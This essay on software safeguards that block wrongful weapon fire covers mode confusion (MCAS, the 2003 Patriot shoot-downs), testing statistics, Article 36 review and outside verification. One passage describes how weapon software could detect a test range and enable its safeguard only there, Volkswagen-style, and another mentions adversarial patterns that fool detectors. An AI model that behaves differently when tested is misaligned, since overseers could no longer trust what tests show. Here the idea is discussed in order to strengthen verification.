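The software switches from enforce to advise if either camera fails, because the designers do not want it to block fire on the evidence of one camera. It also starts in advise after every restart, while the computer aligns the cameras. Both rules are sensible, but the only sign of the change is one small word in the corner of the screen.

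To find what can go wrong, an analyst records how each event changes the machine's mode and the operator's belief about that mode. We assume the operator selects "enforce" mode only when both cameras work.

| Event | Machine's mode | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects a mode | Changes to that mode | Changes to that mode |
| A camera fails | Enforce becomes advise | Stays the same |
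| The computer restarts | Becomes advise | Stays the same |

The safeguard has three modes, and the operator may believe it is in any one of them, which makes nine possible combinations. In six of these the operator is wrong about the mode, so the safeguard may act in a way he doesn't expect.

| Machine's mode | He believes it is in enforce | He believes it is in advise | He believes it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
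| Enforce | Correct | Unexpected block | Unexpected block |
| Advise | Warning, but no block | Correct | Unexpected warning |
| Off | No block and no warning | No warning | Correct |

We start with the safeguard in enforce mode and the operator believing it is in enforce mode. We then apply every event to this pair, and to each new pair that results, until no new ones appear. This reaches five of the nine possible pairs of actual and believed mode. In three of them, the operator's belief is correct. In a fourth, somebody has switched the safeguard off and a restart has put it in advise mode, which produces a surprising but mostly harmless warning.

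The fifth case is the dangerous one, and it takes a single step to reach. The operator selects enforce mode, then dust blinds the thermal camera and the machine drops to advise mode while he still believes it is in enforce. If an ambulance then drives into view and he mistakes it for a rocket truck, he fires, believing the computer would stop him if he were wrong, but in advise mode it only displays a warning and does not block the shot.

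The harm from mode confusion depends on how the operator behaves when he expects the safeguard to block wrongful shots. Suppose careful gunners without a safeguard fire 50 wrongful shots in 10,000, while those who rely on one become careless and attempt 100. In enforce mode, the software blocks 90 per cent of these attempts. Suppose also that it spends a tenth of the time in advise mode without anyone noticing, and that its warnings come too late to help. Then 9 wrongful shots get through in enforce mode and 10 in advise mode, a total of 19, which is still far fewer than 50. But the 10 in advise mode come from only 1,000 shots, in which careful gunners with no safeguard would fire 5 wrongful ones. Unnoticed time in advise mode would have to cover about 44 per cent of the shots to cancel the safeguard's whole benefit.

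This assumes that lapses occur at random. They probably don't, because dust that obscures a camera's view also makes it harder for the gunner to tell an ambulance from a truck.

### Finding the dangerous pairs by computer

Nine pairs can be checked by hand, but a real cockpit or weapon has far too many combinations. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) automates the search. The method represents the machine and the operator's mental model as two lists of states and rules. A program then runs them side by side through every possible sequence of events and stops when they no longer match.

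Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain had to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. He entered the altitude, which armed a function that would level the aircraft off. Just above 4,000 feet he changed the climb mode. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted his rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and because the function was no longer armed, the aircraft kept climbing. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed its altitude. The function had armed and then disarmed, but the only sign of the second change was a label that went blank.

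In Rushby's version, the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude unless he cancels the instruction. The machine has two variables, the climb mode and whether the levelling function is armed. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Two other researchers had already suggested keeping the function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby tried this, and the program found a second surprise. If the pilot pressed the button that holds the present altitude, the autopilot would drop the higher one, though the pilot might still expect to go there later. He undid that part of the repair, and a third surprise appeared. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during the levelling off would think he had cancelled it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore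 the arming button during that phase, and the program searched all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement.

He also added a rule that flips the pilot's belief at random moments to represent forgetfulness. The program then reported many errors. These errors no longer mattered once he added a light showing whether the function was armed and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action.

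That last result is weaker than it looks. The model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single step, so nothing can happen in between. The real captain acted a tenth of a second after the mode changed, which is too soon for anyone to have read a light. A gunner who sees the word "enforce" and pulls the trigger a second later has the same problem if a camera fails in that second.

Rushby also acknowledges that he does not know whether his rules match the real autopilot, and that the method ignores an operator's attention and workload. It can show that a design is bad, but finding no problems only means that the design suits the particular mental model used in the test. The search takes little effort, and Rushby suggests using it to compare a machine with its instruction manual, or to find where a crew trained on one aircraft will make mistakes on another. An army could do both for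 a safeguard before any soldier uses it. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review a family of such methods, which they recommend because people and machines interact in ways that designers find hard to anticipate.

### An unexpected block in self-defence

The obvious fix for the three-mode gun is an alarm that sounds when the safeguard drops to advise. But if the designers also make the safeguard return to enforce automatically and silently when the camera recovers, they create a new fault. The gunner hears the alarm and correctly concludes that the computer will only warn him. When the dust settles, the safeguard returns to enforce, but he still believes it is in advise.

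Suppose a drone attacks a gunner's position at 40 metres per second from 600 metres away, which gives him 15 seconds. The software labels the drone as a civilian aircraft and blocks the shot. He pulls the trigger and nothing happens. A jammed belt, a safety catch or a dead battery would all feel the same. If he needs 3 seconds to accept that the gun is not firing, 5 to check the belt and the catch, 2 to find the message on the screen and 2 to override the safeguard, he has 3 seconds left to hit the drone. If a message beside the sight had named the safeguard and the override as soon as he pulled the trigger, he might have fired after 3 seconds instead of 12.

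The gunner may well skip the search and switch the whole safeguard off. That is reasonable with a drone coming at him, but few people remember to switch it back on. If another gunner takes over at midnight and assumes the safeguard is in enforce mode, the result is the worst pair in the table, because the safeguard will neither block nor warn. The original analysis could not include that pair because it considered only one operator. On the USS Gettysburg, too, a new watch had taken over without hearing that IFF was faulty.

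### Boeing's MCAS

Two airliner crashes show the danger of a protective function acting on false data when the crew does not know which system is opposing their inputs. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, so that the aircraft would handle like older 737s near a stall. It worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, and on each flight it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors.

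On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. When the crew raised the flaps after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain countered it with the electric switch on his control wheel. MCAS stopped, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The crew lowered the flaps, which disabled MCAS, and then raised them, which reactivated it. The captain countered more than 20 of these commands before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

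Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors. Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond and had let MCAS depend on a single sensor. Neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the electric trim, but they did not report everything.

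This was an extreme form of mode confusion because the pilots' mental model of the aircraft did not include MCAS. The effect of the flaps was a clue only to someone who knew that such a function existed. The American accident board added that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted nose-down command without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On the real flights, a stick shaker was rattling the captain's controls and the speed and height readings disagreed.

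After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about the cut-off procedure, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used it in March 2019. Older 737s had separate switches for the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, but on the MAX either switch cut both, which left the crew without the electric trim they needed to raise the nose. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had started the emergency, but objected that the report said too little about how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed.

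Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from the two sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. These changes would suit many weapon safeguards. But an airliner can finish its flight without MCAS, whereas a gun may keep firing after its safeguard shuts down, so the crew needs to know that the safeguard is off.

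### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The case shows how a crew can lose track of what is keeping a weapon from firing, although Patriot was not a safeguard in the sense used here.

Most of the causes in the official account have nothing to do with modes. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a Pentagon advisory panel, lists poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air defence systems, and an operating philosophy that did not suit the war. The designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile raids, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries in operation, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere.

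The first failure was that the software misclassified aircraft as missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that it labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Earlier tests had revealed this weakness, but crew training never covered it. The British inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, so a jet descending towards its base could meet them.

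The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, and according to the British inquiry, the software would probably have changed the aircraft's label if they had waited. They had little besides that label to go on. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot displays its conclusions as icons on a screen, which show operators what the computer has decided but give them little to check it against. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley identifies automation bias as the problem, and puts most of the blame on those who designed the system and trained the crews.

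Two parts of the story look like mode confusion, one of them in the Tornado. The Register (2004) reports that the British defence ministry linked the loss to a failure of the jet's IFF. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power fault, and that the aircrew probably received no warning. If so, they would have flown home believing their aircraft was identifying itself as a friend.

The other example comes from the second Patriot shoot-down. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, the battery was in automatic firing mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Nobody gave an order to fire, but in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire without one. The Defense Science Board's public summary omits this sequence and says there was often too little data to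 establish exact causes, so Scharre's account deserves some caution. If it is right, standby was working as an interlock, and the officer removed it with a command that would have been harmless in the other mode. Work points out that Patriot can revert quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby, but a crew that wrongly believes it already has control would see no need to switch.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Would a clearer mode display have helped? |
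|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF failed, probably without warning | Equipment failure, then mode confusion in the cockpit | Yes, in the Tornado |
| The software labelled jets as missiles | Machine error | No |
| The crews accepted the labels | Automation bias | Probably not |
| Batteries had poor links to other units | Missing information | No |
| An order to make launchers ready led to a launch | Mode confusion, if Scharre's account is right | Yes |

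A better display of modes might therefore have saved one or both aircraft, but it would have left Patriot's main faults in place.

### Fewer modes and announced changes

The surest remedy is to have fewer modes. With *n* modes, the operator can mistake one for another in *n*(*n* − 1) ways, so going from three modes to two cuts the number from six to two. A weapon with four safeguards has 81 combinations of settings if each safeguard has three modes, and 16 if each has two. But if advise is removed, someone has to decide what the safeguard does instead when a camera fails. If it switches from enforce to off, the gunner loses a warning that might have been useful. If it stays in enforce, it will block shots on poor evidence. Two modes are enough for the gun above if its cameras rarely fail.

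Any change that remains should be obvious to the operator. The vanished marker in the simulator experiment is good evidence against signalling a change by removing something, so a drop to advise needs a sound or a new symbol. The rules for Auto GCAS are a sensible pattern. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements to notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and when the jet is too slow for the system to work.

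If dust interrupts the thermal camera 20 times an hour, a gun that sounds an alarm each time the safeguard switches to advise mode and back to enforce will sound 40 alarms an hour, and its crew will soon stop listening. The designers could make the safeguard stay in advise mode until the gunner selects enforce again. This removes the silent return that caused the unexpected block, but leaves the gun without enforcement for longer. They could also make the safeguard ignore interruptions of a second or two, but it might then block a few shots based on one camera.

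The trigger could also signal which mode the gun is in. In advise mode, the gun might require a second pull whenever the software displays a warning. A gunner who expected the software to block the shot would then have a chance to stop before the gun fired, even if a camera had failed a moment earlier. In self-defence, the second pull would take a fraction of a second, much less time than searching for the cause of a silent block.

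### Displayed reasons and a narrow override

A display that gives reasons would have told the Patriot crew that the software had labelled the track as a missile because of how it was descending and because it had not answered an IFF query. The crew might plausibly have then asked whether a jet returning to base would look the same, but there is no way to test this, and a minute leaves little time to read a display. The Defense Science Board recommended changing Patriot's displays and giving operators more control.

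Reasons also need to be current. A safeguard that has lost a camera is no longer the system that passed its tests, so a fixed statement of its reliability could mislead people who, like the West Point cadets, pay attention to such statements. Stale data, like the IFF data on the Gettysburg, can also mislead a crew.

The 737 MAX is a reason to make the override a single control that removes only the block. On the gun, it could permit one shot and then restore the safeguard, so that the midnight gunner does not take over a gun whose safeguard is still off from an earlier fight. The override should also work the same way in every mode. A permanent off switch is still useful, because a crew needs some way to disable a faulty safeguard and because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, being able to turn Auto GCAS off helped pilots to trust it. But it should be obvious when the safeguard is off,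 and a new operator should have to acknowledge this when taking over.

### Training with failures

Manuals alone do not prevent mode confusion. The three pilots, for example, could explain the throttle modes but had not used them. Operators need to practise in the situations where the knowledge matters. After the MAX crashes, American regulators required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

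The Army's inquiry into the Patriot losses criticised training based on "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Defense Science Board wanted simulations with confusing scenarios and surprises. For the three-mode gun, an instructor could make a camera fail without telling the gunner, then see whether he notices before he next fires. Unlike a questionnaire about trust, this exercise would also measure how well the alarm works.

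Such exercises can include only the failures trainers know about. Years before the war, Patriot's testers had seen the software mislabel aircraft, but the crews in Iraq still believed it would not confuse a jet with a missile.

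## What testing and proof can show

Patriot's testers could find mislabelled aircraft because they knew the right label for each one. Testers of a safeguard may start with a much vaguer requirement, such as "never hit a hospital". No number of trials can confirm that a weapon meets it. After 1,000 approaches without a hit, the weapon might still hit a hospital on the next approach, in fog, or from a range nobody tried.

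### Writing a requirement that a weapon can fail

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often untestable, inconsistent or poorly defined. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without bumping into anything. If the arm must not touch objects, it can't pick up the tool. If engineers list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit something missing from the list. "Never hit a hospital" has similar faults, because a hospital can lose its legal protection and no list of hospitals is complete.

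For a missile fitted with MinAI, a testable requirement might specify:

- *The object:* a red cross at least 2 metres wide on a white background, in clear view of the camera.
- *The conditions:* daylight, no smoke, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and a speed of up to 250 metres per second.
- *Missed blocks:* the missile starts to turn away at least 1,000 metres from the cross in 99 per cent of approaches.
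- *False blocks:* the missile aborts in no more than 1 per cent of approaches to targets with nothing protected nearby.

The figures are illustrative, but a missile might well fail to meet them, because the cross would span only about seven pixels at 1,000 metres on the camera described earlier.

A precise requirement also leaves some situations out. This one does not cover night attacks like the gunship's at Kunduz, so a weapon could meet it and still destroy that hospital. Such gaps are acceptable only if crews know the limits and the weapon can detect when it is outside them.

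*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. An anti-radiation missile that homes on the strongest radio source is working as designed when it destroys a civilian transmitter, and the fault lies with whoever fired it near one. A requirement for a safeguard should therefore name the task, the place and the user as well as the error rate.

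### Logic, perception and the crew

In engineering, *verification* means checking that a system meets its requirements, and *validation* means checking that it meets the user's needs. A safeguard required only to recognize red crosses could pass verification but fail validation if most of the people at risk don't wear one.

Three parts of a safeguard's performance need separate evidence:

- *Logic:* if the software detects an unexpected protected object, does it always block the attack?
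- *Perception:* if a protected object is there, does the software detect it?
- *The crew:* do people hit fewer protected objects with the safeguard than without it?

Suppose the logic of a soft block never fails, the software detects 90 per cent of the ambulances that operators mistake for targets, and operators respect 80 per cent of correct blocks. The safeguard then stops 72 per cent (1 × 0.9 × 0.8) of attempted strikes on those ambulances. A mathematical proof of the logic supports only the first of these three assumptions. If operators attempt more mistaken strikes than they would without the safeguard, the number carried out falls by less than 72 per cent.

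### What model checking proved about a simple governor

A safeguard's logic is the easiest part to prove correct. Model checking, the method used to find mode confusions in an autopilot, searches every state a program can reach. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies it to a "consequence engine", which is similar to Arkin's ethical governor but simpler.

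The engine controls a robot that has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, while two people may walk toward the same hole. The robot can save a person by getting in the way. Before each move, the engine simulates every option and scores the harm to each party. It keeps the moves that are least harmful to the people, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot.

In an earlier experiment with small physical robots in every role, the rescuer saved a lone "human" every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

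Model checking needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and a person. In the model, one person never fell and the other fell about 72 per cent of the time. These figures apply to the grid, where the robot could cross the floor in one move, and differ greatly from the experimental results.

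The researchers proved a narrower result by testing the engine alone on every combination of predicted outcomes. It had four possible actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, in total. The engine never chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole unless it predicted the same for all the others.

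The proof is about predictions and assumes they are correct. In the grid model, the robot received direct information from the simulation about when a person was in danger. A real robot would have to work that out from a camera image. If it mistook the person for a lamp post, the person could fall even though the proof was valid.

MinAI's rule is to abort on anything protected that planners did not expect, and it would be just as easy to check. With ten kinds of protected object, each detected or not and expected or not, there are 4¹⁰ cases, or about a million, which a computer can go through quickly. The check is worth doing because it could expose a program that does nothing when the detector returns an error. But it cannot show that the detector's list matches what is in the farmyard.

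Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their engine evaluates only one action at a time, so it may select an action that leaves it with only bad ones. A missile could have the same problem if it turned away from an ambulance and could then reach only a village.

### The rule of three

Nobody can write a formal definition of an ambulance in terms of pixels, so testers have to measure the safeguard's perception in trials. If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

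To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean run, testers usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20.

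| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The main Auto GCAS test programme recorded 1,670 pull-ups without a failure, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.18 per cent, or one failure in roughly 560 recoveries. The true rate may be far lower, but those trials alone can't show that.

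Each failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate. With one failure in *n* trials, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so a test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 0.1 per cent. If engineers repair the fault, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different design.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a one-in-a-billion probability. Demonstrating that rate per flight hour would require flying a single aircraft for about 340,000 years without a failure. Engineers instead combine tests of each part with an argument about how the parts fail together, as they do for the independent locks in a fuze.

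Recognition software will probably fail too often for the rule of three to apply. If it misses 10 out of 100 ambulances in a trial, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. A buyer would need a larger trial to narrow that range.

### Why a clean run can mislead

The rule assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the conditions of use, and tests of recognition software often break that assumption.

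Video makes it easy to count one trial many times. A 10-second approach filmed at 30 frames a second produces 300 images of the same ambulance in the same light. Ten such approaches without a failure produce 3,000 images, which would seem to put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent if each image counted as a trial. But there were only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 25 per cent.

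Conditions can also change between the test range and the war. Suppose the software misses 0.1 per cent of ambulances in clear air and 10 per cent in smoke. If 5 per cent of the test approaches are smoky, it misses about 0.6 per cent. If 40 per cent are smoky in combat, the same software misses about 4 per cent. More trials on the same range would only make the 0.6 per cent figure more precise. The Norwegian test of the M85 used more than 9,000 bomblets, but the M85's failure rate in Lebanon was still about ten times as high.

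An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose one scene in a million contains a pattern that fools the detector. A test of 3,000 random scenes has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it in every scene.

Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions either. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the weather, terrain, traffic and other factors an autonomous system might meet could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. Testers can reduce the number by choosing trials so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. Thirteen factors with three settings each have about 1.6 million combinations, but around 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair. Those trials would catch a detector that misses a cross in dust at sunset, but perhaps not one that fails only when the cross is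 also tilted.

The guidebook also suggests simulation, which could run trillions of scenarios faster than real time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, object that no simulation can fully reproduce a battlefield and that a complete dataset of one is almost impossible to assemble. For those reasons, a simulated run without failures limits the failure rate only in the simulator. But simulation is still a cheap way to find failures. If the simulated missile ignores a cross at a certain angle, testers can build that scene on the range and see whether the real missile does too.

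### What a credible test programme contains

The guidebook advises on testing during development. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for the later tests that decide whether an AI-enabled system is fit for operations. The guidebook excludes the automation of tasks on human-operated systems, which seems to leave out a recognition lock on a crewed gun. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods mature, so it would not cover a safeguard built on a language model. Even so, most of the methods in both documents would suit a safeguard.

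The manual requires testers to withhold an independent test set from the developers, separate from the images the developers use to train and tune the software. Otherwise developers could keep adjusting the software until it passed, without improving its performance on new scenes. The independent set must also contain examples unlike the training data.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of images. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures that test plans must include. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is nearly useless here, because if 50 orders in 10,000 are wrongful, a safeguard that never blocks anything is 99.5 per cent accurate. Recall is the share of wrongful attacks that the safeguard catches, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. A buyer needs both, with precision calculated for the rate of wrongful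 orders expected in service.

*Injected faults.* The guidebook recommends testing AI software with sensor failures, unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks. For a safeguard, testers could cover a camera, feed it an old image, or delay its data by half a second. To decide which faults to inject, they can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how each command in a system could become dangerous. Applied to an abort, its categories would be roughly these:

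- The weapon does not abort when an ambulance is there.
- It aborts a sound attack.
- It aborts too late to turn away.
- It stops aborting too soon, for instance when smoke hides the ambulance for a second.

The last two are easy to overlook if a test records only missed and false blocks. The guidebook describes a case in which experts used this analysis on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the team made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was suspect. The method does not produce failure rates, and its results depend heavily on who carries it out.

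The manual requires testers to measure whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Trials of a safeguard also need to compare crews with and without it, because crews may check less carefully when they have it.

That comparison requires a large trial. Suppose crews mistake 5 per cent of protected objects for targets without the safeguard and 3 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group would have to judge about 1,500 protected objects. The trial would also have to include many other objects, because crews who saw an ambulance every second time would be unusually alert for ambulances. If one object in twenty were protected, which is more realistic, each group would have to make about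 30,000 decisions. Few armies will run such a trial in the field, but crews could make many of the decisions in a simulator.

The manual calls for early detection of *data drift*, where the data a system receives in service move away from the data in its tests. Drift might begin when an enemy paints its ambulances a new colour or when snow falls. The manual also says testers should support functions that disengage a system or return it to a safer mode if problems appear. For a safeguard on a gun, someone has to decide whether these functions should disengage the safeguard or the gun.

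*Retesting after updates.* A change that helps a neural network recognise snow-covered ambulances may make it worse at recognising dusty ones. The manual requires a plan for deciding which changes call for further tests. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to run on different hardware, since the version that fits inside a missile may be less accurate than the one that passed its tests on a large computer. If a safeguard needs 3,000 trials to support its claimed error rate and its maker updates it every month, retesting could take up to 36,000 trials a year. Testers could automate most of these with recorded images, but updating the safeguard less often might be better.

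### Legal review under Article 36

Test results also help states meet a legal duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a review can keep a weapon out of service or attach conditions to its use. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander may carry out the review if they have enough legal expertise and understand the technology well enough.

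More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy, but it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without a treaty.

AI makes the review harder because a system may test well without anyone being able to explain why. Buchan warns that a system's excellent record of telling combatants from civilians could be "more luck than judgement". If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewers, the reviewers may limit the weapon to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout.

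It is less clear whether adding a safeguard to an old weapon triggers a new review. Buchan argues that a material change makes a weapon "new" again. He would require a review when software that defends a state's own networks gains the ability to attack an enemy's, but not when a drone is made lighter to save fuel.

By that test, a replacement arming device that works like the old one probably needs no review. An abort function that steers a missile to a different place probably does, because it changes whom the missile might kill. A lock on a rifle's trigger falls somewhere between, because it adds no direct way to harm anyone but changes what the rifle does when a soldier tries to defend himself.

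Sensors and software count as part of a weapon system when they are integral to it. A state could argue that a safeguard isn't integral, because a function that only prevents attacks isn't needed to carry out an attack. This would matter most for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. The argument is weak if the safeguard shares a missile's seeker and can move its fins.

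Removing or weakening a safeguard may deserve more scrutiny than adding one. Suppose reviewers approve a missile for use near towns only because it can abort. An update that halves its ability to detect ambulances would remove the basis for that approval, even if the missile looks and flies the same. The update should count as a material change under Buchan's test.

Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat the legal review of a weapon. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is not enough for software that changes, and that a change of use also calls for a new review. They give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and later became a targeting system. Australia's guide to legal review extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan rejects continuous review and would repeat the review only after a material change.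 These positions may differ little in practice if testers check every update and refer any significant loss of performance to the lawyers.

Involving weapons-review specialists early would help too. Roberson and colleagues note that Article 36 reviews usually come late in acquisition, when little can still be redesigned. Athena AI's developers brought in these specialists during design and recorded how each neural network performed on footage outside its training data.

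A favourable review does not mean that the safeguard works well. If a missile was lawful without a safeguard, it will usually remain lawful with a poor one, provided that nobody has relied on the safeguard to justify riskier attacks.

### Whether an outsider could check

Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons, and states usually keep the results secret. Another government or an international inspector might want to confirm that a safeguard is present, that it is the version that passed the tests, and that it was on when the weapon attacked. Nobody appears to have shown a reliable way to confirm all three for software in a weapon, though methods from other fields could provide part of a solution.

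*Demonstrations* are the simplest method. An inspector could choose a missile seeker from a depot, have an aircraft carry it toward a mock hospital, and see whether it orders an abort. If the inspector picked 60 seekers at random and all 60 worked, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 5 per cent of the stock lacked a working safeguard. But the owner could change the software in every missile the next day. The software could also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. A missile's software could likewise check whether its coordinates matched the test range and turn the safeguard on only there.

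*Software fingerprints* can solve part of that problem. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. An inspector who knows the fingerprint of the approved software can compare it with that of the software in the weapon. A weapon running other software could be programmed to report the right number, so a secure chip would have to calculate the fingerprint as the software loads and sign it together with a random number that the inspector has just supplied. This shows that the approved software was loaded at that moment, but not that it works properly or that its abort signal is connected to anything. The inspector must also trust that the owner has no copy of the chip's secret key.

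*Sealed hardware* covers the time between inspections. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals that reveal whether anybody has opened a container. A seal on the safeguard's computer could show that nobody had replaced its parts, if the inspector knew what was inside when it was sealed. It could not stop an operator from changing a setting through the normal controls, or a mechanic from bypassing the computer with a wire outside the box. Routine repairs would also break seals, so inspectors would need to be present for them or accept that many seals would be broken for innocent reasons.

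Of these methods, only *logs* provide evidence about actual attacks. The weapon could record its software version, the safeguard's mode and each block or override. If every entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. The owner could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless it had already given an outsider the latest fingerprint. A state could deposit fingerprints every day without revealing any targets, then disclose the relevant entries after a disputed strike.

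Even an unaltered log can be wrong or incomplete. If the software mistook an ambulance for a truck, the log will record a truck. Jamming may also keep a missile from sending its log before impact. Inspectors could compare the number of missiles fired with the number of logs received, but in a war some logs will always be missing for innocent reasons.

An inspection of a physical safeguard stays valid for longer than an inspection of software. Changing the metal cam in a deck gun's cut-out would require a workshop, but an operator may be able to switch off a soft block in seconds, so the time between an inspection and an attack matters more for software.

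Secrecy limits all of these checks. Under the Department of Defense manual, American testers should seek access to the developer's computing environment, the training data, the model's internal parameters and the safety documents. A rival state would be unlikely to get any of this, and if it did, it could use it to design patterns that fool the weapon. France's more modest proposal is for states to exchange information on their review procedures and agree on good practice. That would show how carefully a government says it reviews its weapons, but not what it has installed in them.

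Allies and buyers could learn much more than rivals. A government that buys a missile can make its own acceptance tests a condition of the contract and withhold its test images from the manufacturer. It could also insist on approving each software update and refuse to load any update whose fingerprint does not match that of the version it tested.

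## Whether such safeguards should be required

States sometimes accept rules on weapons that outsiders cannot check. The 1996 protocol on mines limits how often mines may fail to self-destruct but prescribes no test for this, yet more than a hundred states have joined it. Whether states should have to fit safeguards therefore depends less on how hard it is to inspect a rival's missiles than on how much harm the safeguards would prevent and whether anyone can write the duty precisely enough to follow.

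### The moral case

Galliott and Scholz call MinAI a "moral imperative". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hitting a hospital or a surrendering soldier is a grave wrong, even by mistake.
2. A force that can avoid such a wrong at little cost ought to do so.
3. Many weapons already carry seekers, and software can already recognise some protected objects, so adding the check would cost little.
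4. A force that fields such a weapon without the check is therefore acting wrongly.

Galliott and Scholz deliberately keep the duty small. They think building a machine to judge the whole ethics of an attack goes beyond what morality demands, and may even be wrong.

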